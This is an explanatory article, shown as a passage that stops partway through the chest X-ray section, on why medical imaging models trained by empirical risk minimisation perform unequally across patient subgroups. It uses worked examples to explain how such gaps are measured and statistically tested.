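# Performance gaps between patient groups in medical imaging models trained by empirical risk minimisation: how widespread they are and how they are measured

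## Why training for average accuracy can leave some patients worse served

Medical imaging models are computer programs that estimate from a scan or photograph whether a patient has a disease. Researchers have built them for many kinds of image, including chest X-rays, brain scans, photographs of skin lesions and images of the retina. Nearly all of them learn from collected images that each have a recorded diagnosis. A training procedure adjusts the model until its predictions match those diagnoses as closely as possible on average. This is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM). In statistics, "risk" means expected error, and "empirical" means that the error is calculated from the collected examples.

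A model can have good average accuracy and still perform poorly for some patients. To check for this, researchers divide patients into subgroups that share one value of a sensitive attribute, a recorded characteristic such as age, sex, race, skin type or insurance, and measure the model on each subgroup separately. The subgroup gap is the best subgroup's result minus the worst subgroup's. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) used the term "representation disparity" for high overall accuracy combined with low accuracy in a minority. Its opening example was speech recognition, which makes more errors on minority accents.

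### The training objective

A diagnosis model is a function $f$ that takes an image $x$ and outputs a score $f(x)$ between 0 and 1, which is higher when disease looks more likely. To turn the score into a yes or a no, someone has to pick a decision threshold $t$, and the model classifies the image as positive when $f(x) \ge t$. Clinics can pick different thresholds, so the same score can lead to different results depending on the clinic.

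Training works on the score. Each example consists of an image $x_i$ and a label $y_i$, which is 1 for disease and 0 for no disease, and a loss function $\ell$ puts a price on the mismatch between score and label. Deep networks often use the logarithmic loss, which charges 0.11 for a score of 0.9 on a diseased image and 2.30 for a score of 0.1. Out of all the functions the network can represent, ERM looks for the one with the lowest average price over the $n$ training examples:

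$$\hat f = \arg\min_f \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big)$$

Subgroups appear nowhere in this formula, but they are easy to bring out. Sort the examples by subgroup, write $n_g$ for the number of examples in subgroup $g$ and $R_g(f)$ for the average loss within it, and the same quantity becomes

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big) = \sum_{g} \frac{n_g}{n}\, R_g(f)$$

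Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, write the error over a whole population as an average of group errors weighted by each group's share. If one group supplies 90% of the images and another 10%, lowering the larger group's loss by 0.01 counts for as much as lowering the smaller group's by 0.09. The same weights apply at each training step. *BRIDGE the Gap*, a 2026 paper on automated essay scoring, derives that each group's contribution to the gradient (the direction in which training moves the model's parameters) is proportional to its share of the examples.

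None of this yet means that the smaller subgroup does worse. That depends on whether the two subgroups need different things from the model.

### Two subgroups, one rule

Suppose there are 1,000 patients, 900 in subgroup A and 100 in subgroup B. The model receives only one number from each image, the width of a shadow, which is uniformly distributed from 0 to 10 mm in both subgroups. A shadow means disease if it is at least 5 mm wide in subgroup A or at least 3 mm wide in subgroup B. The model has to apply the same cut-off to everybody, and its loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one.

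A cut-off of 5 mm classifies everyone in A correctly but misses the 20 of B's 100 patients whose shadows measure between 3 and 5 mm. That makes 20 errors in 1,000, or 98% accuracy. Lowering the cut-off to 4 mm catches ten of those twenty patients, but it also misclassifies as ill 90 healthy patients in A with shadows between 4 and 5 mm, which raises the total to 100 errors. At 3 mm, B has no errors and A has 180. ERM therefore selects 5 mm, because each millimetre below that adds 90 errors in A and removes only 10 in B. This leaves B with an error rate of 20%, which lowers overall accuracy by only 2 percentage points.

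Even with a nearly equal split of 510 and 490 patients, the best cut-off is still 5 mm, because each millimetre moved towards the smaller subgroup's rule adds 51 errors and prevents 49. Hashimoto and colleagues describe the same behaviour in estimating a median, where the larger of two groups determines the whole solution, however small its majority. Estimating a mean instead gives a compromise between the groups. The shadow example does too if the loss grows with the square of the distance between the cut-off and each subgroup's own rule, but the best cut-off is then 4.8 mm, which is still very close to A's rule.

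If disease started at 5 mm in B too, the 5 mm cut-off would make no errors in either subgroup, even with a split of 99 to 1. Petersen, Holm and colleagues (2023) draw this contrast for medical models generally in *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning*. Underrepresentation need not do harm where one decision boundary is best for all groups, but where the best boundaries differ and the model or its inputs cannot accommodate both, ERM optimises for the majority.

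In an intermediate case, the patient's subgroup can also be inferred from the image, so a flexible network could apply 5 mm to A and 3 mm to B and get every patient right. Petersen and colleagues think it unclear whether training would find such a rule, because the smaller group supplies few examples and these carry little weight in the objective.

### Reading a model's results

Errors come in two kinds, and a single error rate mixes them. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, illustrate the usual measures with ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery how likely an ovarian tumour is to be malignant. It is not an image-reading network, but the measures are the same for anything that outputs a score. With the decision threshold at 10%, ADNEX sorted 894 women like this:

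| | Malignant tumour | Benign tumour |
|---|---|---|
| Score at or above the threshold | 414 | 164 |
| Score below the threshold | 20 | 296 |

Prevalence is the share of the group that has the disease, here 434 of 894, or 49%. Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients the model classifies as positive, 414 of 434, or 95%. The false positive rate is the share of healthy patients it classifies as positive, 164 of 460, or 36%.

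Two further measures, AUC and calibration, are calculated from the scores themselves rather than from the table. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased patient scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. It is 0.5 for a model that guesses, 1 for a perfect model and 0.91 for ADNEX. Calibration is how closely the scores match actual frequencies. In a well-calibrated model, one in ten patients with a score of 0.1 should turn out to have the disease. ADNEX did less well on calibration, as there were 23% more malignant tumours than the sum of its scores.

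AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Van Calster and colleagues note that dividing every ADNEX score by 100 would leave its AUC unchanged, although even women at extreme risk would then score too low to be recommended advanced surgery. If only one subgroup's scores shrank this way, the AUC within that subgroup would not change, but its sensitivity at the shared threshold would be zero. Rolf and colleagues also note that AUC, unlike the training loss, does not split into subgroup parts. It compares pairs of one diseased and one healthy patient, and some pairs include patients from two different subgroups.

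Prevalence affects some of these measures but not others. Sensitivity is calculated only from the diseased column of the table and the false positive rate only from the healthy column, so changing the mix of the two columns doesn't change either of them, or the AUC. It does change plain accuracy and also calibration, as van Amsterdam (2024) explains in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*. ADNEX was right about 79% of the 894 women. In a group where each kind of tumour looked the same but only 10% were malignant, its accuracy would drop to about 67%, because false alarms among benign tumours would count for more. Accuracy would then differ by 12 points between the two groups, even though the model handles each kind of tumour identically in both.

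Differences in prevalence also complicate accuracy comparisons in real data. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, a 2026 study, used an algorithm to search for subgroups in which a model for detecting an enlarged heart performed poorly. Accuracy ranged from 0.61 to 0.92 across subgroups whose prevalence ranged from 0.08 to 0.61. But AUC also varied, from 0.67 to 0.89, so differences in prevalence could not fully explain the performance gaps.

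### Where a gap can come from

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split a model's error in each group into three parts. Noise is the error even the best possible model would make, because the input does not fully determine the answer. Bias is the error that arises when the model's predictions, averaged over possible training sets, differ from the best model's, as with the single cut-off in the shadow example. Variance is the error that comes from which training examples the developers happened to collect. The gap between two groups is the sum of their differences in noise, bias and variance. More data from the worse-served group can reduce its variance and sometimes its bias, but not its noise. Reducing noise requires better images or additional measurements.

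In medical imaging the candidates are roughly these:

- A small subgroup carries little weight in the objective, and its few examples leave more to luck. How much this matters varies a good deal: Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, found that some subgroups gain from a larger share of the training data and others not at all.
- Prevalence may differ between subgroups, in which case signs of group membership in the image become clues to the diagnosis. Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023), in *No Fair Lunch*, consider this legitimate for age and Alzheimer's disease, but not where the difference only reflects who had access to a clinic.
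- Label bias means that the recorded diagnoses are wrong more often, or in a different direction, for one subgroup. Jones and colleagues give the example of software that extracts labels from radiology reports and works better in some languages than in others.
- Image acquisition can differ, because hospitals use different machines and protocols and position patients differently. In the enlarged-heart study, sensitivity was 0.12 higher on posteroanterior X-rays, for which the beam enters through the patient's back.
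- A shortcut is a feature that accompanies the diagnosis in the training data without being part of the disease. Xu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Progress and Prospects for Fairness in Healthcare and Medical Image Analysis*, mention models that recognise skin lesions by markings on the skin nearby; such a model will fail patients who have the lesion without the marking.
- Disease can simply be harder to see in one subgroup. Breast tissue partly obscures the chest in frontal X-rays, and Petersen and colleagues suggest this as a reason why models do worse on women for some chest diseases.

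Several of these causes can act at once, and they can also offset one another. Ferrante and Echeveste (2024), in *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications*, observe that groups with poor access to care tend to be scanned later, when the disease is more advanced and easier to detect. A model may then appear to work well for these groups even though it would miss their early cases. Label bias makes gaps even harder to measure, because if the test labels contain the same systematic errors as the training labels, some of the model's wrong predictions will be counted as correct.

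### What a gap costs, and why ERM is the yardstick

Lower sensitivity makes a patient more likely to go home with undetected disease, while a higher false positive rate leads to more needless scans, biopsies or operations. These harms are rarely equal. Van Calster and colleagues explain that using a 10% threshold for ADNEX means accepting up to nine needless advanced operations for each one on a malignant tumour.

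In the shadow example, moving the cut-off from 5 to 4 mm finds ten more diseased patients in B and adds 90 false alarms in A. A doctor who considers one missed case as bad as nine false alarms would have no reason to prefer either cut-off. Counting all errors equally favours 5 mm, which produces 20 errors compared with 100 at 4 mm. Part of the apparent conflict between the majority and the minority is therefore a decision about how to weigh the two kinds of error.

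Other training methods are designed to protect the smaller group, some by showing the model that group's images more often. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) compares ERM with alternatives including group distributionally robust optimisation, which minimises the loss of the worst-off subgroup instead of the average loss. In the shadow example, this method would select 4 mm, where both subgroups have an error rate of 10%.

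Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is the natural baseline, partly because it is the default and ignores sensitive attributes. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) also gives a mathematical reason. If a model has the lowest average loss over the whole population, any model with different subgroup losses must be worse for at least one subgroup. Otherwise, it would be better for at least one subgroup and no worse for the rest, so its weighted average loss would be lower than the minimum, which is impossible.

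The proof assumes a model that achieves the lowest possible average loss. A real network trained on a limited sample only approximates this, which leaves some room for methods that help everybody. The result also concerns the training loss, not AUC or sensitivity, and it does not show that ERM divides errors well between groups. Jones and colleagues think ERM is appropriate when the differences between groups in the training data are legitimate and will persist where the model is used, but inappropriate when, for instance, the labels carry a bias that ought to disappear. Still, a new method has to show that it improves on ERM for somebody without unacceptable losses elsewhere. *MEDFAIR* (Zong, Yang and Hospedales, 2022) compared ten alternatives with ERM and found that none did significantly better.

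The same three researchers also claim that "bias widely exists in ERM models trained in different modalities". By bias they mean a gap in predictive performance between subgroups, on more than one measure; a modality is a type of image, such as X-ray or MRI. Xu and colleagues also write that such differences "exist widely", and cite studies of the brain, chest, heart and skin that compare patients by sex, age, race or skin tone. These citations don't show how many other studies tested for gaps and found none. The claim nevertheless extends across modalities, diagnostic tasks and sensitive attributes. If it is right, a developer who trains a model by ERM on a new kind of scan should expect a gap before measuring one.

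## How a gap is measured, and how large a gap chance alone produces

Testing a model on each subgroup separately gives one score per subgroup, such as an AUC. Researchers usually reduce these scores to a single summary measure before they call a model fair or biased, and the choice of measure can change the conclusion. Chance also affects the scores, because each is calculated from a limited number of patients.

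### Summarising the subgroup results

Write $m_1, \dots, m_K$ for the results of $K$ subgroups on one performance measure, and $\bar m$ for their average. The subgroup gap, the worst-group value and the variance between groups are then

$$\text{gap} = \max_k m_k - \min_k m_k, \qquad \text{worst} = \min_k m_k, \qquad V = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k}(m_k - \bar m)^2$$

The gap is easy to read, but it depends on only two of the subgroups. AUCs of 0.90 and 0.85 give the same gap as AUCs of 0.65 and 0.60, although the second model is of little use. A developer can also close the gap by making the model worse for the best subgroup. Doing so does not improve the worst-group value, but a worst-group AUC of 0.70 may come from a model that fails one subgroup or from a task that is hard in all of them. The variance includes every subgroup, but it gives a subgroup of 20 patients as much weight as one of 20,000.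 Its units are also squared, so the standard deviation is easier to interpret.

Equalised odds applies to a model's yes-or-no results at a decision threshold. DiCiccio, Vasudevan and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests*, define it as equal sensitivity and equal false positive rates in all groups. Auditors often reduce this to one number by taking the larger of the gap in sensitivity and the gap in false positive rate. That number doesn't show which rate differs, or whether the group with more false alarms also has fewer missed cases. It also depends heavily on the threshold. At a threshold of 0, the model classifies everybody as positive, so both rates are 1 in every group and equalised odds holds perfectly, although the results are useless.

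### Measures that change with prevalence or subgroup size

Precision is the share of positive results that are correct, and recall is another name for sensitivity. The area under the precision-recall curve averages precision over all levels of recall, and researchers often recommend it when a disease is rare. But precision depends on prevalence. A model with a sensitivity of 69% and a false positive rate of 16% has a precision of 81% in a subgroup where half the patients are ill, but only 32% where one in ten is. The areas would therefore differ between these subgroups even if the model handled diseased and healthy patients identically in both. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) proves that optimising this area favours the higher-prevalence subgroup when the prevalences are far enough apart.

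Expected calibration error has a similar problem with subgroup size. To calculate it, one sorts patients into bins by score, compares the average score in each bin with the actual frequency of disease, and averages the absolute differences. Because these differences cannot cancel out, chance alone pushes the result above zero. If a model is perfectly calibrated and every score in a bin is 0.5, the observed frequency will differ from 0.5 by an average of 0.12 with ten patients in the bin, and by about 0.013 with 1,000. A smaller subgroup will therefore look worse calibrated simply because it has fewer patients.

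Ricci Lara, Mosquera and colleagues (2023), in *Towards unraveling calibration biases in medical image analysis*, found that unequal group sizes can make a model look worse calibrated for the smaller group. Their dataset of skin lesion photographs had about 20 times as many light-skinned as dark-skinned cases. AUC did not differ significantly between the two groups, but several calibration measures looked worse for dark skin. When they cut the light-skinned test set down to the size of the dark-skinned one, the differences disappeared. The smaller sample could also have hidden a real difference, so they repeated the exercise with artificial scores whose calibration they knew. Expected calibration error still rose as the test set shrank, most visibly in well-calibrated models.

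*On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) combines two earlier corrections for the effect of sample size on calibration error, and recommends a rescaled area under the precision-recall curve for rare outcomes. AUC, sensitivity and false positive rate do not need these adjustments, because their expected values do not depend on the number of patients or, in principle, on prevalence.

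### Ranking gaps and threshold gaps

A ranking gap is a difference in AUC between subgroups, and a threshold gap is a difference in their error rates at a shared decision threshold. A model can have a large threshold gap and no ranking gap.

Suppose that in subgroup A the scores of healthy patients follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those of diseased patients a normal distribution with mean 1.5 and the same standard deviation. The clinic uses a threshold of 1.0. (These scores can fall outside the range from 0 to 1, but squeezing them into it would change nothing below as long as their order stayed the same.) With $\Phi(z)$ for the probability that a standard normal value is below $z$,

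$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\tfrac{1.5}{\sqrt 2}\right) \approx 0.86, \qquad \text{false positive rate} = 1-\Phi(1.0) \approx 0.16, \qquad \text{sensitivity} = 1-\Phi(1.0-1.5) \approx 0.69$$

In subgroup B, healthy and diseased patients both score 0.5 higher than in A. In subgroup C, healthy patients score the same as in A, but diseased patients score 0.5 lower.

| Subgroup | AUC | False positive rate | Sensitivity |
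|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.86 | 0.16 | 0.69 |
| B: all scores 0.5 higher | 0.86 | 0.31 | 0.84 |
| C: diseased patients' scores 0.5 lower | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.50 |

B's AUC is the same as A's because the distance between the scores of healthy and diseased patients has not changed. A threshold of 1.5 for B would bring both of its error rates back to A's. No threshold can do this for C. Lowering C's threshold to 0.5 raises its sensitivity to 0.69, but also raises its false positive rate to 0.31. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) conclude that a ranking gap requires a better model, while developers can address a threshold gap by changing the threshold, without retraining.

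It is not obvious whether B is worse off than A. Among 1,000 patients at 10% prevalence, the model misses 31 cases in A and 16 in B, but it raises 143 false alarms in A and 278 in B. The model disadvantages B if judged only by false positive rate, but A if judged only by sensitivity.

B's shift does not change the AUC within either subgroup, but it does affect comparisons across subgroups. One such measure, xAUC, is the probability that a diseased patient from one subgroup outranks a healthy patient from the other. It is 0.76 when the diseased patient is from A and the healthy patient is from B, and 0.92 in the reverse case. If a hospital used the scores to decide whom to scan first, A's patients would wait longer.

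A shift like this can be correct. In the example, each additional point of score multiplies the odds of disease by $e^{1.5}$, so a shift of 0.5 multiplies them by $e^{0.75}$, or about 2.1. If prevalence is 10% in A and 19% in B, the odds of disease are 2.1 times as high in B, and the shifted scores are exactly right because a given score corresponds to the same risk in both subgroups. A separate threshold for B would equalise the error rates, but it would deny B's patients further tests at a risk level where A's patients get them. If prevalence is the same in both subgroups, the model overstates the risk in B and the separate threshold corrects an error. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* illustrates the conflict with prevalences of one third and two thirds. In that example, a model that outputs every patient's true risk has identical AUCs in the two groups but unequal error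 rates, and forcing the error rates to match would make its risk estimates wrong.

The pattern also appears in real data. In the paper on *meval*, a statistical toolbox for medical imaging, Sutariya and Petersen (2025) trained a network on chest X-rays and compared racial groups on the label "no finding". One of the error rates differed significantly between the groups, but AUC did not. In *KAISEN* (2026), an audit of clinical risk models, gaps in AUC were smaller than gaps in equalised odds.

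### The gap expected by chance

Each subgroup's measured performance is its true performance plus an error that depends on which patients happened to be in the test set. If true performance is the same in every subgroup, the gap between the best and worst results equals the largest error minus the smallest. This difference is never negative and almost never exactly zero, so a model that performs equally well on every subgroup will still show a gap in almost every test.

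The average gap produced by chance alone depends on the number of subgroups and on the standard error $s$, the typical size of the error in one subgroup's result. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, with the same $s$ in each subgroup, the average gap is a fixed multiple of $s$. University of York's *Factors useful in the Construction of Control Charts* lists these multiples, which engineers use in quality control, as 1.13 for two groups, 1.69 for three, 2.06 for four and 2.33 for five. For two groups, the difference between the errors has a standard deviation of $\sqrt2\,s$, and the average absolute value of a zero-mean normal variable is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ times its standard deviation, which gives $2s/\sqrt\pi \approx 1.13s$. If the two groups have different standard errors, the same reasoning gives about $0.80\sqrt{s_1^2+s_2^2}$, so the smaller subgroup largely determines the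 result.

For sensitivity and false positive rate, the standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, where $p$ is the rate and $n$ the number of diseased or healthy patients. AUC is harder, because it compares pairs and each patient appears in many of them. The usual approximation comes from Hanley and McNeil, in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, published in 1982. For an AUC of $A$ with $n_1$ diseased and $n_0$ healthy patients,

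$$s^2 = \frac{A(1-A) + (n_1-1)(Q_1-A^2) + (n_0-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_1 n_0}, \qquad Q_1 = \frac{A}{2-A}, \qquad Q_2 = \frac{2A^2}{1+A}$$

*Confidence intervals for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve* (2018) defines $Q_1$ as the probability that two random diseased patients both outrank the same healthy patient, and $Q_2$ as the probability that one diseased patient outranks two healthy ones. If pairs that share a patient were independent, both would equal $A^2$ and only the first term would remain. The other two terms account for the shared patients. *The utility of angiopoietin-2 and blood cell-derived biomarker indices*, a study of patients with acute lung failure, used the formula to check whether the 193 patients already recruited for an earlier study would give a precise enough estimate. The standard error was 0.047 for an expected AUC of 0.75, with 41 patients in one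 class and 152 in the other, and the 95% confidence interval ran from about 0.66 to 0.84.

Suppose the model from the previous example performs exactly the same in every subgroup as it does in subgroup A, and each subgroup has 500 test patients, 50 of whom have the disease.

| Measure | True value everywhere | Standard error | Average gap, two subgroups | Average gap, four subgroups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
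| AUC | 0.86 | 0.034 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| Sensitivity | 0.69 | 0.065 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| False positive rate | 0.16 | 0.017 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

So even if a model served four patient groups equally well, a study of 2,000 patients would report an AUC gap of 0.07 on average. Its worst-group AUC would also be too low, averaging about 0.82. The estimates are imprecise because each group has too few diseased patients. Doubling their number would lower the standard error of each group's AUC from 0.034 to 0.025, while doubling the number of healthy patients would leave it at 0.034.

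The Hanley-McNeil formula can underestimate the standard error. It assumes independent observations, which *Artificial Intelligence for Breast MRI Lesion Classification* notes as a weakness when patients contribute several lesions each. It also assumes a particular shape for the score distributions. An alternative is to use $A(1-A)/\min(n_1,n_0)$, an upper bound on the variance that holds for any continuous distribution of independent scores. In the example, it gives a standard error of 0.050. In simulations with equal AUCs, Lotfinia and colleagues found that tests based on the Hanley-McNeil variance falsely detected a gap up to 31% of the time, compared with up to 9% for tests based on the bound.

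### Subtracting the noise

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six other summary measures, including the ratio of best to worst and the average distance from the mean, and found that all six are also too high on average. In their simulation they divided 5,000 people into between 5 and 150 groups, and this upward bias grew with the number of groups because each group became smaller. The bias can distort comparisons between sensitive attributes. For example, a model could appear to treat people more unequally by language than by age only because the dataset distinguished 40 languages and 15 age groups.

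For the variance between groups, they could calculate the bias exactly. If $V_{\text{true}}$ is the variance of the true values and $s_k$ the standard error in group $k$, the measured variance is on average

$$E[V] = V_{\text{true}} + \frac1K\sum_k s_k^2$$

The correction, which statisticians have known since the 1950s, is to estimate the second term, subtract it from the measured variance, and replace any negative result with zero. Suppose the four subgroups in the example have measured AUCs of 0.82, 0.84, 0.87 and 0.90, which gives a gap of 0.08 and a variance of 0.00123. The squared standard error is 0.00118, so chance alone would produce nearly all of that variance. Subtracting the squared standard error leaves 0.00005, which lowers the estimated standard deviation from 0.035 to 0.007.

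The corrected figure is also uncertain, and ordinary bootstrapping does not give a reliable confidence interval for it. Bootstrapping repeats the calculation on many new samples, each the same size as the test set and made by drawing patients from it at random with replacement. The original results already contain sampling noise, and each redraw adds more. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups with identical true performance and found that 95% intervals for the variance between groups never included the true value of zero, with or without the correction. They then derived a "double-corrected" estimator that subtracts both sources of noise, and its intervals included zero more than 99% of the time. When they applied it to a model that predicts income from census records, apparent differences in sensitivity by race and by age were no longer significant.

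### Testing whether a gap is larger than chance

A test has a narrower purpose than an estimate. It is used to judge whether a gap as large as the one observed would be surprising if all subgroups had the same true performance. The procedure of Lotfinia and colleagues handles several difficulties that simpler tests do not account for.

1. Calculate the observed gap $\hat\Delta$ on the full test set, leaving out subgroups that are too small. They require at least 20 labelled images, including at least one with the finding and one without.
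2. Draw 1,000 bootstrap samples of patients, and include all images of each patient every time that patient comes up. Images of one patient resemble each other and so carry less information than images of different people. If 100 patients had five identical images each, counting 500 independent images would make the standard error less than half as large as it should be.
3. Centre the results on no difference. In each bootstrap sample $b$, subtract from each subgroup's value $m^*_{kb}$ its own value $\hat m_k$ on the full test set, and calculate the gap between what is left:

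$$\Delta^\circ_b = \max_k\,(m^*_{kb}-\hat m_k) - \min_k\,(m^*_{kb}-\hat m_k)$$

This removes any real differences and leaves only sampling noise. The average of these values is the gap expected by chance.
4. Count how many of the $B$ centred gaps are at least as large as the observed one. The p value is that count plus one, divided by $B+1$.
5. Correct the p values for the number of tests.
6. Report the critical value, roughly the smallest observed gap that would have been significant before the correction in step 5. It is the average of the centred gaps plus 1.645 times their standard deviation.

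Step 5 matters because audits usually involve many tests. If a model has no true gaps, twenty independent tests still have a 64% chance of producing at least one p value below 0.05. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* uses the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies every p value by the number of tests and so keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%. The procedure above uses the less strict Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results. This is often more useful with thousands of tests, but a few of the significant gaps are then likely to be spurious.

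For four subgroups of 500 patients each, as in the example, the critical value in step 6 is about 0.12 for AUC. A gap of 0.10 in an audit of that size would therefore be non-significant.

### Permutation tests

Another way to simulate a world without gaps is to shuffle the group labels among the patients, recalculate the gap and repeat. Shuffling makes the groups alike in every respect, including prevalence and the kinds of patients in them. As DiCiccio and colleagues point out, it therefore does not test specifically whether a model's AUC or sensitivity is the same in groups that may differ in other ways, which is usually what an auditor wants to know.

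In their simulation, group A has 200 people, 80% of them positive cases, and group B has 200 people, 20% of them positive cases. The model misses 10% of the positive cases in both groups, so there is no gap in sensitivity. A test at the 5% level should raise a false alarm 5% of the time, but the plain permutation test did so in 12% of runs. This happens because sensitivity in B depends on only about 40 people, whereas after shuffling each group has about 100 positive cases. The difference in sensitivity between the shuffled groups therefore varies only 80% as much as it does between the original groups, and ordinary fluctuations are too often counted as significant.

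The remedy is to divide each difference by its own standard error before comparing it with the shuffled differences. This is called studentising, and it reduced the false alarm rate to 4.9%. According to *Randomization Inference* (2024), the studentised test is exact if the groups have identical distributions, and approximately valid in large samples if only the quantity of interest is equal across groups.

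In the same simulation, a simple bootstrap test did little better than the plain permutation test, with false alarms in 11% of runs, so DiCiccio and colleagues prefer permutation. The six steps above also rely on bootstrapping, which is a reason for some caution about them. When Lotfinia and colleagues shuffled race among patients to check their procedure, it gave false alarms 5% to 7% of the time, close to the intended 5%. But shuffling also evens out prevalence between the groups, so their check did not cover the unequal prevalence that caused trouble in the simulation.

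The *meval* toolbox, by Sutariya and Petersen, implements the studentised permutation test for medical imaging. If auditors combine attributes into twelve subgroups, these form 66 pairs, and after correcting for 66 tests only the largest gaps would be detectable. Sutariya and Petersen therefore compare each subgroup with a complementary group that differs from it on every attribute, which requires only twelve tests. Women under 25, for example, are compared with men aged 25 or over. This comparison leaves out older women and young men, whereas the enlarged-heart audit compared each subgroup with everybody else, so the two methods can lead to different conclusions about the same subgroup.

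The toolbox applies the Holm correction, which gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni but detects somewhat more differences. It reports confidence intervals for all results and uses a different method for AUCs from 50 or fewer samples, where the standard one is unreliable. In one demonstration with skin lesions, accuracy differed significantly between subgroups but AUC did not, and the differences in accuracy seemed mainly to follow prevalence.

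### Very small subgroups

Standard formulas are unreliable when a subgroup has only a handful of patients. If a model finds all five cancers in a subgroup, its measured sensitivity is 100% and the formula for the standard error gives zero, as if there were no uncertainty. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses two tests. It applies the usual large-sample test if both the subgroup and the rest of the population have at least 30 people with each result. Otherwise it uses a Bayesian calculation that starts by treating all possible rates as equally plausible, then updates on the observed counts. For five cancers found out of five, the same calculation gives a 95% interval for sensitivity from 54% to nearly 100%.

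They also calculated the minimum subgroup size needed for a difference to be significant. Their main example is the rate of negative decisions. If a model gives negative decisions to 90% of the population, a subgroup needs at least 35 members, all with negative decisions, for its higher rate to be significant, because 35 out of 35 would occur with a probability of 2.5% even if the subgroup's true rate were 90%. The same calculation applies to sensitivity. If a model detects 90% of cases overall, finding every case in a subgroup with fewer than 35 diseased patients is not enough to show that it works better for that subgroup.

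A yes-or-no verdict discards the size of a gap. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes a measure called significant excess, the distance between zero and the nearer end of the confidence interval. A gap of 0.10 with an interval from 0.04 to 0.16 has an excess of 0.04, while the same gap with an interval from −0.02 to 0.22 has none because the interval includes zero. Researchers can use this measure to rank models by the part of their gaps that noise cannot explain. However, a score of zero may mean either that a model performs equally well across groups or that the test set was small.

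Another option is to borrow information from similar patients. In *Model-based metrics*, Miller, Gatys and colleagues (2021) fit a statistical model to the scores of all patients at once and derive each subgroup's AUC or false positive rate from it. For instance, a sample of a few thousand Americans might include only a few dozen Black men aged 39 to 52, so the results for Black men aged 26 to 39 help to estimate theirs. For small subgroups, these estimates were more accurate than the usual ones. However, the method assumes that neighbouring subgroups resemble each other, which may be false for a subgroup on which the model being evaluated performs unusually badly. Miller, Gatys and colleagues recommend checking the statistical model's fit and returning to the usual estimates if it is poor.

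### Why a non-significant gap is not equality

*Subgroup Validity in Machine Learning for Echocardiogram Data* (2025) compared models that read ultrasound images of the heart. One model seemed to do better on white patients than on Black or Asian patients, but the difference was not significant. The confidence interval for its balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) was 21 percentage points wide for white patients and 67 to 100 points wide for the other groups. An interval 100 points wide includes every possible value, from always wrong to always right, so the lack of a significant difference does not show that the model was fair.

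Larger studies can miss real gaps too. Lotfinia and colleagues created artificial gaps by adding random noise to one group's scores. Their test detected the gap 64% of the time when the median AUC gap was 0.078, and 25% of the time when it was 0.042.

The size of a gap does not show whether it is statistically significant. In *KAISEN*, combinations of race and insurance had the largest average equalised odds gap in the audit, 0.70, but these results also had the least evidence behind them. The gap by access to food was only 0.19, yet it was significant for all 16 diseases. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* argues against relying on tests at all. It recommends reporting a confidence interval for every subgroup and letting experts in the field decide which differences matter. This avoids false verdicts, but readers of a study with 40 intervals have to pick out the alarming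 ones themselves.

Evidence of equality requires a different test, called an equivalence test. Researchers decide in advance how large a difference they would tolerate, say 0.05 in AUC, and conclude that two subgroups are equivalent only if the whole confidence interval for the difference, usually a 90% interval, lies within that margin. At an AUC of 0.86, two subgroups of 500 patients, each with 50 diseased, could never pass, because the interval would extend 0.08 either side of zero even if the measured AUCs were identical. To have an 80% chance of passing when the true AUCs are equal, each subgroup would need about 4,000 patients, 400 of them diseased.

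## Chest X-rays: the underdiagnosis study and the dispute over it

Much of the evidence on subgroup gaps in chest X-ray models comes from three public image collections, each from one American hospital. Software extracted the labels from the radiologists' reports.

| Collection | Hospital | Years | Images | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | Beth Israel Deaconess, Boston | 2011–2016 | 371,858 | 65,079 |
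| CheXpert | Stanford Hospital | 2002–2017 | 223,648 | 64,740 |
| ChestX-ray14 | NIH Clinical Center, Bethesda | 1992–2015 | 112,120 | 30,805 |

Seyyed-Kalantari, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *CheXclusion*, trained one network on each collection and another on all three combined, then compared sensitivity between subgroups for each disease label. They had race and insurance data only for MIMIC-CXR, where the gap between the best and worst race groups averaged 0.23 across labels and the gap between insurance types averaged 0.10. Depending on the training data, the average gap ranged from 0.05 to 0.19 by sex and from 0.22 to 0.41 by age. Hispanic patients did worse than the median race group for 9 of 13 diseases. Patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes, did worse than the median insurance group for 10 of 13.

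Some of this is chance, and it is hard to know how much. For emphysema in ChestX-ray14, the gap between age groups was 1.00, meaning the network found every case in one age group and none in another. Only 1% of the patients in that collection were over 80. The confidence intervals don't help much, because they reflect only the variation between five training runs, all tested on the same patients. They leave out the chance variation in which patients ended up in the test set.

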